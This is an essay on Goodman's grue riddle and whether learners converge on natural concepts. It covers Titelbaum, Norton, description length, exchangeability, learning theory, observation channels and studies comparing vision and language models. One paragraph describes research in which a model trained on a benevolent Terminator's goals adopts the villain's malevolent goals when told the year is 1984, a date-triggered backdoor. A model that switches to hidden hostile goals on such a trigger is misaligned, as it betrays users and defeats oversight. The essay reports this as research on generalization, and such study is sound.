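The reply still needs an account of what the true distribution is. Suppose that every emerald, past and future, is green. If the true distribution just records this, it gives "both green" a probability of 1. The batches then have no entropy, so colour is a constant and so is each batch's grue status. A constant is trivially a natural latent, so the test can't distinguish green from grue. The 1-bit latent we began with requires a distribution that gives the early batch some probability of being blue, and that also gives probabilities for the late batch's colour in that case.

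One way to do this is to count kinds of gemstone. Among all the kinds that are green or blue, e is the fraction whose late batch differs from the early one. That makes e an ordinary frequency, but it describes gemstones in general, and emeralds might be an exception.

Another way is to appeal to what gives emeralds their colour. Sober doubts that a hypothesis has an objective probability unless it describes a possible outcome of some chance process, and he finds it unclear what process could have chosen between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But he suggests that people expect emeralds to be alike because they think emeralds share a microscopic structure that determines their colour. If so, then had the early stones been blue because of their structure, the late stones would have been blue too, and e is close to 0. Warren appeals to the same kind of fact when he points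 out that looking at an emerald doesn't colour it.

On this reading, the reply succeeds in giving a clear sense in which the facts could favour green, and this sense is the same in either vocabulary. The two premises that placed green among the environment's summaries and kept grue out become a single claim, that the true value of e is close to 0. By the theorem, any learner who has the true distribution, and whose latents fully explain how the batches are connected, can also compute the shared colour from those latents to within a small error.

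The support for the claim about e, however, comes from mineralogy and optics, not from the theorem. Mineralogists have observed the structure of emeralds only in stones examined before T, so Bruno can accept all of their observations and still hold that unexamined stones have a different structure, or that the same structure makes them blue.

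## What a learner can know before the date

Suppose that unexamined emeralds are like examined ones, so green is the right predicate to project. Before T, a learner has only the records of examined stones and their own principles of reasoning. Several principles seem to select green. But Bruno, who expects the late emeralds to be blue, may be able to restate a principle in terms of grue and bleen and get the opposite result. When he can't, we need to find what the principle assumes that he denies.

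### Reading the predicates off the evidence

A learner can't tell from the records alone which predicates to project, as Titelbaum (2010) proved in *Not Enough There There*.

For example, a language whose only basic colour words are "green" and "grue" can describe all four kinds of stone.

| Green? | Grue? | Kind of stone |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | green, examined before T |
| yes | no | green, not examined before T |
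| no | yes | blue, not examined before T |
| no | no | blue, examined before T |

Swapping "green" and "grue" everywhere changes the record of an examined green stone from "green and grue" to "grue and green", which means the same. But it also changes "green and not grue", the prediction that an unexamined stone is green, to "grue and not green", the prediction that it is blue. So if a method that depends only on the pattern of the words favours the green prediction over the blue one, it must also favour the blue prediction over the green one, given the same record. That is a contradiction, so such a method can't favour either prediction.

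Titelbaum's theorem covers any evidence and two hypotheses that are logically independent, meaning that the three can be true or false in any combination. Suppose someone draws a whole number from 1 to 10 at random and reveals that it is at most 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7". Of the five remaining numbers, three are odd and two are between 4 and 7. Titelbaum shows how to build a language in which swapping some predicates exchanges the two hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged.

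The construction pairs each possibility that fits only one hypothesis with a possibility that fits only the other. Among the numbers up to 5, 1 and 3 fit only the odd hypothesis, and 4 fits only the other. To make the counts equal, one can split 4 into two cases using an unrelated property, such as whether the drawn ticket's mass in grams has a 3 in its first decimal place. One can then define new predicates so that a swap takes each possibility to its partner. The proof assumes that another independent property is always available for the splitting, which seems safe.

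So if evidence ever favours one of two such hypotheses, some predicates must already have had a special role. Evidence rules out possibilities but doesn't rank the ones that are left. In the number example, the ranking comes from treating the ten numbers as equally likely.

Titelbaum then considers a learner called Pedro, who accepts that some properties are natural and wants to discover which. Pedro's evidence doesn't logically imply any list of natural properties, so he has to work out which list it favours, and to do that he already needs a list. Working out the list and the favoured hypotheses together doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the whole procedure, whatever its steps. Starting from a provisional list and adjusting it until everything fits doesn't help either. Two learners with the same evidence could follow this procedure, one with "green" on the starting list and the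 other with "grue" in its place. If they finish with different lists, the result depends on where they started, and if they finish with the same list, the procedure itself must have treated green and grue differently.

This answers the question for any learner who starts with no preference among predicates. Titelbaum sees three ways to respond. One is to say that people can identify the special properties by reason alone. He thinks this would require an implausibly strong ability, given how judgements about which properties are special have changed. For example, Aristotelian physicists thought it natural for objects to move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it, a rule that changes with location much as grue changes with the date of examination.

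Another response, which Titelbaum calls hard externalism, is that evidence favours some hypotheses because of facts about nature, but learners can't determine when it does. The true value of e, the probability that a late batch of emeralds differs in colour from an early one, could be a fact of this kind. Titelbaum objects with the case of Roxy, a chemist of the 1780s whose evidence is evenly balanced between oxygen and phlogiston. Roxy imagines many experiments and predicts the results that the oxygen theory implies. If oxygen's being a natural kind is enough to justify those predictions, she can infer that the theory is correct from the number of results it predicts, without doing any experiments. Externalists have replies to similar cases elsewhere, and Titelbaum doesn't expect to convert them. But hard externalism concedes the point at issue here, since it implies that even if nature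 favours green, no one could work this out before T.

Titelbaum prefers to say that evidence favours hypotheses only relative to something about the learner, such as a native language or a set of prior probabilities. A learner with such a starting point can still learn a great deal. Each of the remaining candidates supplies a starting point, which Bruno may or may not have reason to share.

### Complete translations and physical differences

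*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) argues that Bruno undermines his own case if he claims that his view of emeralds is as good as Gwen's because he can translate every statement of her science into grue terms. If the translation covers everything, we have strong reason to think that the two sciences describe the same facts in different words. If it leaves something out, the omission can give us a way to distinguish green from grue.

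In Norton's main illustration, every length doubles at T, every process takes twice as long, and every mass halves. The speed of light and Planck's constant keep their values, and no one could detect the change using the laws of physics, provided we ignore gravity. Norton sets gravity aside because its measured strength would quadruple. On this description, an emerald reflects green light at 550 terahertz before T and infrared light at 275 terahertz afterwards. But clocks and spectrometers change in step, so a spectrometer still displays 550. Anyone who insists that the emerald has really changed must posit a difference that no statement of the science can express. Norton concludes that a good account of induction shouldn't choose between the two descriptions.

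To get this kind of symmetry with separate objects, he has to invent a strange world where each emerald is shaped like a left hand, a right hand or a sphere, and has its own space with no path to any other. Nobody could carry a glove between two emeralds to compare them, so there is no fact about whether two hand-shaped emeralds match. "All emeralds are right-handed" and a grue-like rival that switches hands at T then both mean only that no emerald is a sphere. Real emeralds share one space, so we can put two of them side by side.

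Suppose we ask Bruno what frequency, in terahertz, a spectrometer will display when it measures a late emerald. If he says about 550, he agrees with Gwen and only his vocabulary is unusual. If he says about 650, which is in the blue range, he is predicting a physical difference between early and late stones. Being able to translate his words into hers doesn't support that prediction.

Norton thinks the symmetry breaks because gems of one type generally have the same physical properties, including colour. He accepts that we know this through further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and he treats their justification as part of the old problem of choosing among continuations of a pattern. His argument is convincing about what Gwen and Bruno disagree over, but it doesn't give Gwen a way to win before T, because Bruno can accept Norton's generalization, like the findings of mineralogy, for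 examined stones only.

### Simplicity and the reference language

Many people's first answer to the riddle is that green is simpler. One precise measure of simplicity is description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The length depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with the help of a translation program of fixed length. So for two languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every result x,

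|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the description lengths of x in the two languages. People often take this to mean that the choice of language hardly matters. That is reasonable when the descriptions are much longer than c, but the emerald hypotheses are short.

Suppose that in a language with built-in terms for green and blue, "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits to state and "all emeralds are grue" takes 60. In a language with built-in terms for grue and bleen, the lengths are reversed. Under a standard rule, each extra bit makes a hypothesis half as probable. A learner with the first language therefore begins with odds of 2⁴⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one, in favour of green, while a learner with the second begins with the same odds in favour of grue.

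As Sober showed, records made before T don't change these odds, so after a million emeralds the learners still disagree as much as they did at the start.

After T, the records begin to distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis allows exceptions and gives a 99% chance to the colour it predicts. Each green stone then shifts the odds towards green by a factor of 99, so seven are enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one against it. The constant stops mattering in the sense that a learner with a bad language makes a limited number of bad predictions before recovering. But here those predictions start at T, and they include the one Goodman asked about.

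We can't choose between the languages by seeing which is easier to translate into the other, because the same short program translates in both directions. It swaps the two words wherever they are applied to stones not examined before T, so running it twice restores the original. Neth argues more generally in *Random Emeralds* that a preference for simpler hypotheses won't solve the riddle unless we have a further reason to prefer some languages. The amount of physical resources needed to run a program might supply one, but that is a different quantity from the program's length.

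### What trained networks do

When a neural network's training data fit several rules, tests on new cases can show which one it learned. In ordinary photographs, an animal's outline and the texture of its coat nearly always occur together, so a learner could use either to name the animal. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two in a 2019 study, using images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For a standard network trained on photographs, the figure was about 22%. It rose to about 81% when the researchers trained the same kind of network on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of randomly chosen paintings.

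Language models can even extend a rule that changes with the date. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's villain. It had presumably learned when the films are set from its earlier training.

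These experiments show that learners have biases and that earlier training can change them, but not that a bias is justified. Even if every network trained before T extended green, Gwen and Bruno would both have predicted that those networks would succeed on every emerald so far.

### Exchangeability and random order

Brian Skyrms developed a Bayesian account of projectibility in 1994. A central idea in this literature is exchangeability, which means that the order of observations makes no difference to their probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that a learner with exchangeable beliefs about a long sequence of ravens must expect their confidence that the next raven is black to be close to the actual frequency of black ravens after enough observations. Someone who starts out confident of seeing 100 black ravens and then a white one doesn't have exchangeable beliefs.

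Exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning. A learner who gives every sequence of colours the same probability treats their order as irrelevant, as exchangeability requires, but also treats each stone like a separate toss of a fair coin. Neth points out that after 99 green emeralds, this learner still gives a probability of one half that the hundredth is green. To project colours, a learner also needs to give uniform sequences extra weight.

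Even beliefs about just two stones can be exchangeable in colour terms but not in grue terms. In Neth's example in *Random Emeralds*, one stone is examined before T and the other after. The learner is sure that the stones are the same colour and thinks they are probably blue.

| Colours, in order | Probability | The same stones in grue terms |
|---|---|---|
| green, green | 0.4 | grue, bleen |
| blue, blue | 0.6 | bleen, grue |
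| green, blue | 0 | grue, grue |
| blue, green | 0 | bleen, bleen |

When the outcomes are described by colour, the only two that differ only in order are "green, blue" and "blue, green", and both have probability 0. When they are described in grue terms, "grue, bleen" and "bleen, grue" differ only in order, but their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. So the learner's beliefs are exchangeable for colour but not for grue.

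Neth derives exchangeability from two conditions on the learner's beliefs. The learner must think that all orders of examining the stones are equally likely, and that learning which stones are green would provide no information about the order. The proof starts by fixing which stones are green. If k of n stones are green, k! × (n − k)! orders produce any given pattern of colours with k green stones, since we can rearrange the green stones among themselves and the blue ones among themselves. This number is the same for every such pattern, and all orders are still equally likely, so the patterns are equally likely.

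This severely limits the prior probability that all emeralds are grue. The hypothesis requires the green stones to come before the blue ones, which is only one of the possible orders. If the first five stones must be green, the prior probability is at most 1 in 252 for ten stones, 1 in 15,504 for twenty and about 1 in 2.1 million for fifty. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because stones of a single colour have only one possible colour pattern.

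A learner can use this before T. Suppose a sealed bag holds 20 emeralds, each green or blue, and the learner picks ten at random to examine now, leaving the rest until after T. The learner starts by treating every number of green stones from 0 to 20 as equally likely. If the first ten are all green, the probability that the other ten are all green is 11/21, or about 52%, and the probability that they are all blue is about 3 in a million.

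Bruno can do the same calculation with "grue" in place of "green", and conclude that there is a 52% probability that the other ten are all blue. But he then has to believe that knowing which stones are grue would tell him nothing about how the lots fell. If he thinks a stone is grue however the lots fall, he must think it is green if they select it for examination now and blue if they don't. So he is committed to a connection between the lottery and the colours of stones in a sealed bag. Neth says that expecting such a connection almost amounts to believing in magic, and emphasizes that speaking the grue language doesn't commit anyone to it.

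This is the best reason that a learner can have before T. It works in either language, and it requires Bruno to give up only a belief that few people would defend. Still, it is a reason only for those who already accept that colour is independent of the lottery. Patrick Suppes similarly holds in *Learning and Projectibility* that a Bayesian can use exchangeability in an experiment only if persuaded that the conditions stay the same throughout. Neth leaves open what justifies beliefs about independence and allows that there may be no objective justification. Skyrms thought that someone who regards probabilities as personal judgements has no objective way to break the tie.

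### The fewest changes of mind

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of which methods eventually reach the truth, and how efficiently. It offers a reason to project green that doesn't depend on green being probable. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Oliver Schulte applied it to the riddle and found that the efficient methods project green.

One measure of efficiency is how many times a method might have to change its conclusion. Suppose a learner considers the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, and a grue hypothesis for each possible date. If the learner projects green, they keep doing so until a blue emerald turns up. The date it turns up shows which grue hypothesis is correct, so the learner changes their mind at most once.

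Suppose a learner who has seen only green stones concludes that all emeralds are grue, with the date T set for next year. If the stones stay green after T, any method that is sure to reach the truth must eventually switch to "all emeralds are green". A blue stone could still turn up later and force another change. So a learner who ever projects grue before its date risks two changes of mind, one more than a learner who always projects green until they see a blue stone.

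Translation into the grue language doesn't affect this result, because the possible sequences of colours are the same whatever we call them. The result does depend on the set of rival hypotheses. Suppose Bruno takes seriously "all emeralds are grue", with T as the date, along with every hypothesis on which emeralds are grue up to some date and bleen from then on. If the change comes at T, all emeralds are green.

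| Hypotheses the learner takes seriously | What to project to risk the fewest changes |
|---|---|
| Green, and grue with a single date T | Green or grue, since each risks one change |
| Green, and grue with every possible date | Green |
| Grue with date T, and every later or earlier change from grue to bleen | Grue with date T |

The argument therefore works for anybody who wants to avoid changes of mind and already accepts the second set of hypotheses in the table. It gives no reason to prefer that set to Bruno's, and it doesn't make the prediction about the next emerald more likely to be true. If emeralds are in fact grue, a learner who follows Schulte's rule will be wrong at T and then correct the mistake.

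### Wider evidence and expired dates

A learner can also look beyond the emeralds in the notebook, at how different kinds of evidence fit together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher (not the David Armstrong whose universals Lewis discussed), proposed a test of this kind. The test suits Dorst's version of grue, on which a green stone would have to turn blue at T to stay grue. We can usually learn an object's colour without learning the date, and the date without learning the colour, but we hardly ever learn that something is currently grue without learning about its colour or the date.

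Suppose someone wakes in a dim room, not knowing whether T has passed, and glances at a stone. Before the glance, all four combinations of date and colour are equally likely. The glance makes green nine times as likely as blue.

| | Before the glance | After the glance |
|---|---|---|
| Before T, green | 25% | 45% |
| Before T, blue | 25% | 5% |
| After T, green | 25% | 45% |
| After T, blue | 25% | 5% |

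Armstrong's test measures how strongly the date and the category are linked. For colour, we multiply the probabilities of "before T, green" and "after T, blue", then divide by the product of the probabilities of the other two combinations. This ratio is 1 before the glance and (45 × 5) / (5 × 45) = 1 after it. For grue, we do the same with "before T, grue" and "after T, bleen", and the ratio rises from 1 to (45 × 45) / (5 × 5) = 81. A category is natural, relative to the date and the expected kinds of evidence, if ordinary evidence leaves its ratio unchanged, as it does for colour but not for grue.

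The calculation assumes that a green stone will look the same after T as it does now. Bruno could instead assume that a glance will favour grue over bleen by nine to one on both sides of T. The grue ratio would then stay at 1 and the colour ratio would jump to 81. Every glance so far has taken place before T, so both assumptions fit the evidence we have. The test is useful for comparing categories once we know what kinds of evidence to expect, but it can't establish what evidence we will get after T.

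The most direct evidence about switches is that many dates have already passed without one. Suppose a learner gave a probability of one half to emeralds being green and divided the other half evenly among 1,000 grue hypotheses, one for each of the next 1,000 years. After 900 years without a blue emerald, 900 of those hypotheses are false. The probability of green rises from 50% to about 91%, so the expired dates count against the grue hypotheses as a group.

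Bruno's hypothesis has survived too, and its probability has risen by the same proportion as green's, from 0.05% to about 0.09%, so the odds between green and his version of grue are still 1,000 to 1.

Gwen might reply that so many dates have been quiet, with no switch, that a switch at T is unlikely. But this is an induction about dates, and Bruno can define a grue-like predicate for dates too. A date is "quitched" if it comes before T and emeralds don't switch then, or if it is T or later and they do. Every date so far has been quitched as well as quiet. To project "quiet" instead, Gwen has to assume that T is like the earlier dates in the relevant way, which is the same kind of assumption she needed about the emeralds. And whenever a date passes without a switch, someone can define a new grue with a later date.

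## Whether learners must share observation channels

So far, Gwen and Bruno have examined the same stones with the same kind of eyes. A learner with different senses might never record colour, and could then hardly settle on "green". A learner's observation channel consists of the senses or instruments it uses to get data and the way it divides that data into variables. If learners agree only when they share channels, their agreement may be due more to those channels than to the emeralds.

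### Two cameras

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, imagines two systems with the same goals looking at the same scene through cameras that differ only in that one records colour and the other black and white. After both have explored for a while, only the first has a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to attribute this to the cameras, but suspects that for any concept, one could build a system whose senses miss it. The hypothesis would then need a proviso that the learners have similar senses, on top of provisos about their surroundings, constraints and goals. With enough provisos, it becomes the uncontroversial claim that learners who are alike in every respect form the same concepts.

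Even for the gas, the best case for natural abstractions, which summary is natural depends on the learner's observation channels. Suppose a sealed box holds a mixture of argon-36 and argon-40, which are chemically the same but differ in weight. A learner who can't tell them apart summarises the box by its energy, volume and number of atoms. A learner with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, needs a fourth number to record how many there are of each kind. Each summary is good for the learner who uses it. So a summary is natural relative to a set of distinctions, which the learner's receptors fix, at least initially. The learner can discard some of these distinctions but can't recover any that its receptors never made.

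Wentworth replied in the comments on Harwood's essay that learners don't need similar senses to converge, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. A weaker learner will use only some of the natural abstractions around it, and weak learners with similar senses will tend to use the same ones.

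The discovery of infrared shows how this can happen. In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel put thermometers just beyond the red end of a spectrum of sunlight and found that they warmed up. He couldn't see the rays, but they heated the mercury, which visibly expanded. An instrument turns a difference the learner can't detect into one the learner can. Two learners who keep building instruments should therefore end up able to make many of the same distinctions, even if they started with different senses.

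The black-and-white system could do something similar by holding blue glass in front of its lens, which would darken yellow things and leave blue things fairly bright. In 1861, James Clerk Maxwell demonstrated a colour photograph made by combining black-and-white photographs taken through different coloured filters. Harwood allows both systems to explore and interact with the world, so a capable system with a black-and-white camera could discover colour if it could find some coloured glass and had a reason to try it.

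I find no comparable shortcut for deciding how capable a learner has to be.

Wentworth's comment doesn't give a capability threshold, so whenever two learners fail to converge, a defender can answer that one of them isn't capable enough yet. Testing the reply requires a measure of capability that doesn't count shared concepts. Another commenter mentions Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, as evidence that other senses can substitute for sight and hearing. But the speaker already has the concepts and is trying to pass them on, so the example shows less about what a learner would discover alone.

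### From green to the absorption spectrum

Emeralds are a form of beryl, a mineral that is colourless when pure. Their colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium, which take the place of some of the aluminium in the crystal. These atoms absorb much of the violet light and much of the yellow, orange and red, and what remains looks green. The surrounding crystal matters too. Chromium also colours rubies, but in a ruby's crystal it absorbs at slightly shorter wavelengths, and the stone looks red. (Gemmologists reserve the name "emerald" for green beryl and call blue beryl aquamarine. To keep Goodman's riddle from having a trivial answer, we can take "emerald" to mean beryl with enough chromium or vanadium in it.)

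An eye records much less than this. Most people have three types of cone, the cells responsible for colour vision, and each type adds up the light it receives across a wide range of wavelengths. The response of cone type i is

Rᵢ = the sum over wavelengths of L × S × Cᵢ,

where L is the amount of light falling on the stone at each wavelength, S is the fraction that the stone sends to the eye, and Cᵢ is the cone's sensitivity. If we divide the visible range into 31 bands, S consists of 31 numbers, but the eye reduces them to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to alter the stone's spectrum without altering what the eye records, as long as every fraction stays between 0 and 1. Stones or lights that differ in spectrum but look the same are called metamers. Green glass can match an emerald by eye, for example, while a spectroscope, which spreads light out by wavelength, tells them apart.

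Other species distinguish colours differently. Dogs have two types of cone and confuse many reds, yellows and greens. Honeybees have three types of colour receptor, but one responds to ultraviolet, so two stones that look the same colour to us may look different to a bee. Most birds have four types of cone. The riddle depends only on the contrast between green and blue, which dogs and bees can usually detect, but none of these animals would sort all stones exactly as people do.

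Learners who examine the same objects through different observation channels can have different natural latents. Suppose all emeralds have the same spectrum, which is equally likely to be any of four. Two of the four look green and two look blue. For a learner who examines two batches by eye, the shared colour is an exact natural latent of 1 bit. For a learner with a spectroscope, the natural latent is the shared spectrum, which contains 2 bits. Colour is not a natural latent for this second learner. It is still redundant, because the learner can read it from either batch, but it does not mediate between the batches, because they share another bit of information once their colour is known.

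The two learners still have something in common. Let F₁ and F₂ be the spectra of the two batches, and E₁ and E₂ the eye's records, which are functions of the spectra. If a latent R can be computed from E₁ alone and from E₂ alone, it can also be computed from F₁ alone and from F₂ alone. By the theorem that a mediator determines a redund, any latent M that mediates between the spectra therefore determines R. With errors, the bound is

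H(R | M) ≤ I(F₁; F₂ | M) + H(R | E₁) + H(R | E₂).

This result assumes that the learners agree on the probabilities of the eye's records. It gives a guarantee in only one direction, since the learner with the spectroscope can recover green but the learner without one can't recover the spectrum. Neither the human nor the bee colour record is a function of the other, so the result doesn't directly relate the two species' concepts.

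Capable learners would therefore probably converge on the absorption spectrum, or on the chromium and crystal structure that explain it. They could calculate from the spectrum whether something is green if they knew how human cones respond, but a learner with no interest in people might never do so. This weakens the claim that natural abstractions are the concepts people use every day, but the argument for objective projectibility allows for it, since its fourth premise covers either green or the physical property that underlies it.

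The choice between green and the spectrum makes no difference to Goodman's prediction. If late emeralds have the same spectrum as early ones, they will look green in the same light. Bruno can also define a spectral version of grue, which applies to stones that are examined before T and have the usual emerald spectrum, or are not examined before T and have a certain blue spectrum. Whether the early and late batches share this property or an ordinary spectrum again depends on e, the probability that the batches differ.

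### A sensor for grue

A stranger channel could hide the regularity altogether. Suppose all emeralds share one colour, which is equally likely to be green or blue, and a learner's sensor displays only "grue" or "bleen". The learner uses the sensor once on each stone, examining half the stones before T and half after, in random order, and cannot tell which stones it examined before T.

If emeralds are green, the sensor displays "grue" for the early stones and "bleen" for the late ones, and if they are blue, the words swap. Each word has a probability of one half in both cases, so one report carries 0 bits about the shared colour. A million reports also carry 0 bits, because they look like tosses of a fair coin either way.

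A learner with a clock gets the full bit from one report, because "grue" means green before T and blue after T. If the clock is wrong one time in ten, each report provides about 0.53 bits. A learner without a clock who knows that 90% of the stones are early also gets about 0.53 bits per report, because "grue" then usually means green.

The same calculation works in reverse if emeralds share a grue status instead of a colour.

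| What all emeralds share | Colour sensor, no clock | Grue sensor, no clock | Either sensor with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A grue status | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

As the example shows, Harwood is right that changing the sensor can remove a regularity from a learner's data, but Wentworth is also right that adding another instrument can restore it. The missing instrument here is an ordinary one.

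An engineer could build the grue sensor by connecting a colour sensor to a clock that swaps the labels at T. Until then, it would behave exactly like a colour sensor that displays unusual words, and the learner's own clock would always read "before T". So before T, a learner with a grue sensor has the same evidence as Gwen and Bruno. The clock adds information about the shared colour only once the learner examines stones from both sides of T.

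### Dividing the data into variables

Better instruments don't remove a deeper form of the objection. The theorems about natural latents and condensation start with variables that the learners already share. *Condensation* points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. It suggests treating the given variables as questions that interest the learner, and says these variables can include things the learner has already come to believe in. On this reading, the uniqueness theorem shows that learners with the same questions and probabilities will organise the answers in corresponding ways, but not that they will ask the same questions.

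What a learner records about emeralds can determine what it predicts about them. A learner who treats the entries in a list as interchangeable will predict that emeralds first observed after grue's cutoff date are green if the list records colours, and blue if it records grue-sensor readings. Neither list includes dates, so the learner never considers whether they matter.

Wentworth's reply that physical influences are local helps only a little here. *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* points out that an evolving creature's senses would not normally deliver variables that mix the states of widely separated places. We can therefore expect learners to treat separate stones separately, but the grue vocabulary also treats them separately.

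Instruments also work at a particular scale. An emerald's green depends on how much chromium the light passes through. If a stone 4 millimetres thick transmits 10% of the orange light entering it, a sliver a hundredth as thick transmits about 98%, ignoring reflection, and looks almost colourless. A learner that studied only such slivers, or single atoms, would have no obvious use for the colour of a whole gem. Learners that get their data from people receive a further selection, because ordinary cameras record roughly the range of light that people can see, and people choose what to photograph, describe and keep. Even combining every human dataset would give a learner only what people have measured.

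These points count much more against the claim that every learner would reach the same answer than against the claim that the facts favour green. If all emeralds absorb orange light, a learner that never measures light is missing a fact about emeralds but doesn't hold a rival view of them. Harwood allows for a similar position, that the world has an objective set of abstractions but many learners never use it.

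### Comparing models of pictures and text

Researchers have looked for convergence across channels by comparing neural networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data and tasks. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, with pictures and sentences corresponding to the shadows.

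Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the share that matched, so 1 means that all the neighbours match, and the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. They left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

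They also gave a theoretical argument for an idealised world. It concerns learners that represent two observations a and b as similar according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If each channel gives every event a different label, the choice of labels doesn't affect the events' probabilities, so K is the same for every channel. This applies to a grue sensor with a clock, whose four readings correspond one to one with those of a colour sensor with a clock. It doesn't apply to either sensor without a clock, because each then gives the same label to different events. The argument explains how learners with different channels could come to agree, but like the natural latent test, it gives no reason to prefer green to grue or grue to green.

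Huh and colleagues accept that real channels lose information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two channels share may limit how far their representations can agree. They thus concede much of Harwood's point, but this doesn't conflict with Wentworth's reply, which is about learners that can build new instruments. A network that learns from a fixed collection of captions can't do that, so these experiments test a weaker kind of convergence than the one Wentworth expects.

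Some later work supports the original finding. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared a broad range of vision-only and language-only models whose training collections did not overlap, and found that they agreed on fine distinctions that also matched human judgements. Because the collections were separate, the models can't have agreed by memorising the same files. But people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, so the models could agree because both collections reflect what people notice and how they classify it.

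### Larger collections and stricter scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores without any real increase in agreement. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Image and text models still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

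Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked whether even the agreement about neighbours came from using so few pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the closest match might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million picture-caption pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both learned from pictures, or both from text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

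The score for pictures and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at 1% of the total. So the models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. On a set of photographs with captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving once captions reached about 100 to 250 words, and it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. This suggests that missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

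*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern by changing the scoring. Across 204 pairs of models, agreement weakened as the test required their similarity values to match more closely, and the advantage of larger vision models became less clear.

Researchers still disagree about whether better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of the problem to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was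 still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Their test used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that the agreement is mostly about broad categories.

Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, in language models whose representations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. This somewhat supports the idea that what different learners share is low-dimensional. But we can't tell from it where the shared part comes from, because all of these experiments varied the models, the captions or the scoring, and kept human-made data on both sides of each comparison.

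They also measure something different from what the natural latent theorem guarantees. The theorem implies that one learner's latents contain enough information to calculate another's, but not that the two learners will place the same items close together, so low scores don't refute it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that high scores wouldn't show that the models represent reality either, and connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state inside a learner occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, we need some reason to say that it represents horses and not "horse or cow on a dark night". Even if two networks have matching states, we could still need a reason to say that those states represent green and not grue.

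### Colour in models that have only read about it

Colour offers a more direct test, because a model trained only on text receives no visual input. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. They found a significant correspondence, which was stronger for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of the variation seemed to come from how the words are used, including which other words they tend to appear with.

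Huh and colleagues reproduced the result and added a version with pictures. They measured how often colours occur together in a collection of small photographs, and recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours as from text. However, ordinary digital photographs store each colour as three numbers chosen to suit human eyes, so most of the spectrum is lost before the file reaches a model. CIELAB is also based on human vision. The agreement between text and pictures is therefore evidence that text preserves something about how colours look to people, but it can't show that a learner with different eyes would find the same arrangement.

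Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined five text-only models and one also trained on images. They used 8,521 colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages and 21,364 more fanciful names in six. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 means that two sets of colours have the same pattern of similarities. The models' agreement with CIELAB generally ranged from 0 to 0.2 and was usually highest in the early layers. Agreement between languages within the same model ranged from 0.15 to 0.7.

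Descriptions agreed much better with CIELAB when they contained a basic colour term such as "red" or "green". In one model, agreement was 0.36 for descriptions with such a term and 0.09 for the others. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a structure that languages partly share, and that this structure comes more from how people use colour words than from how colours look.

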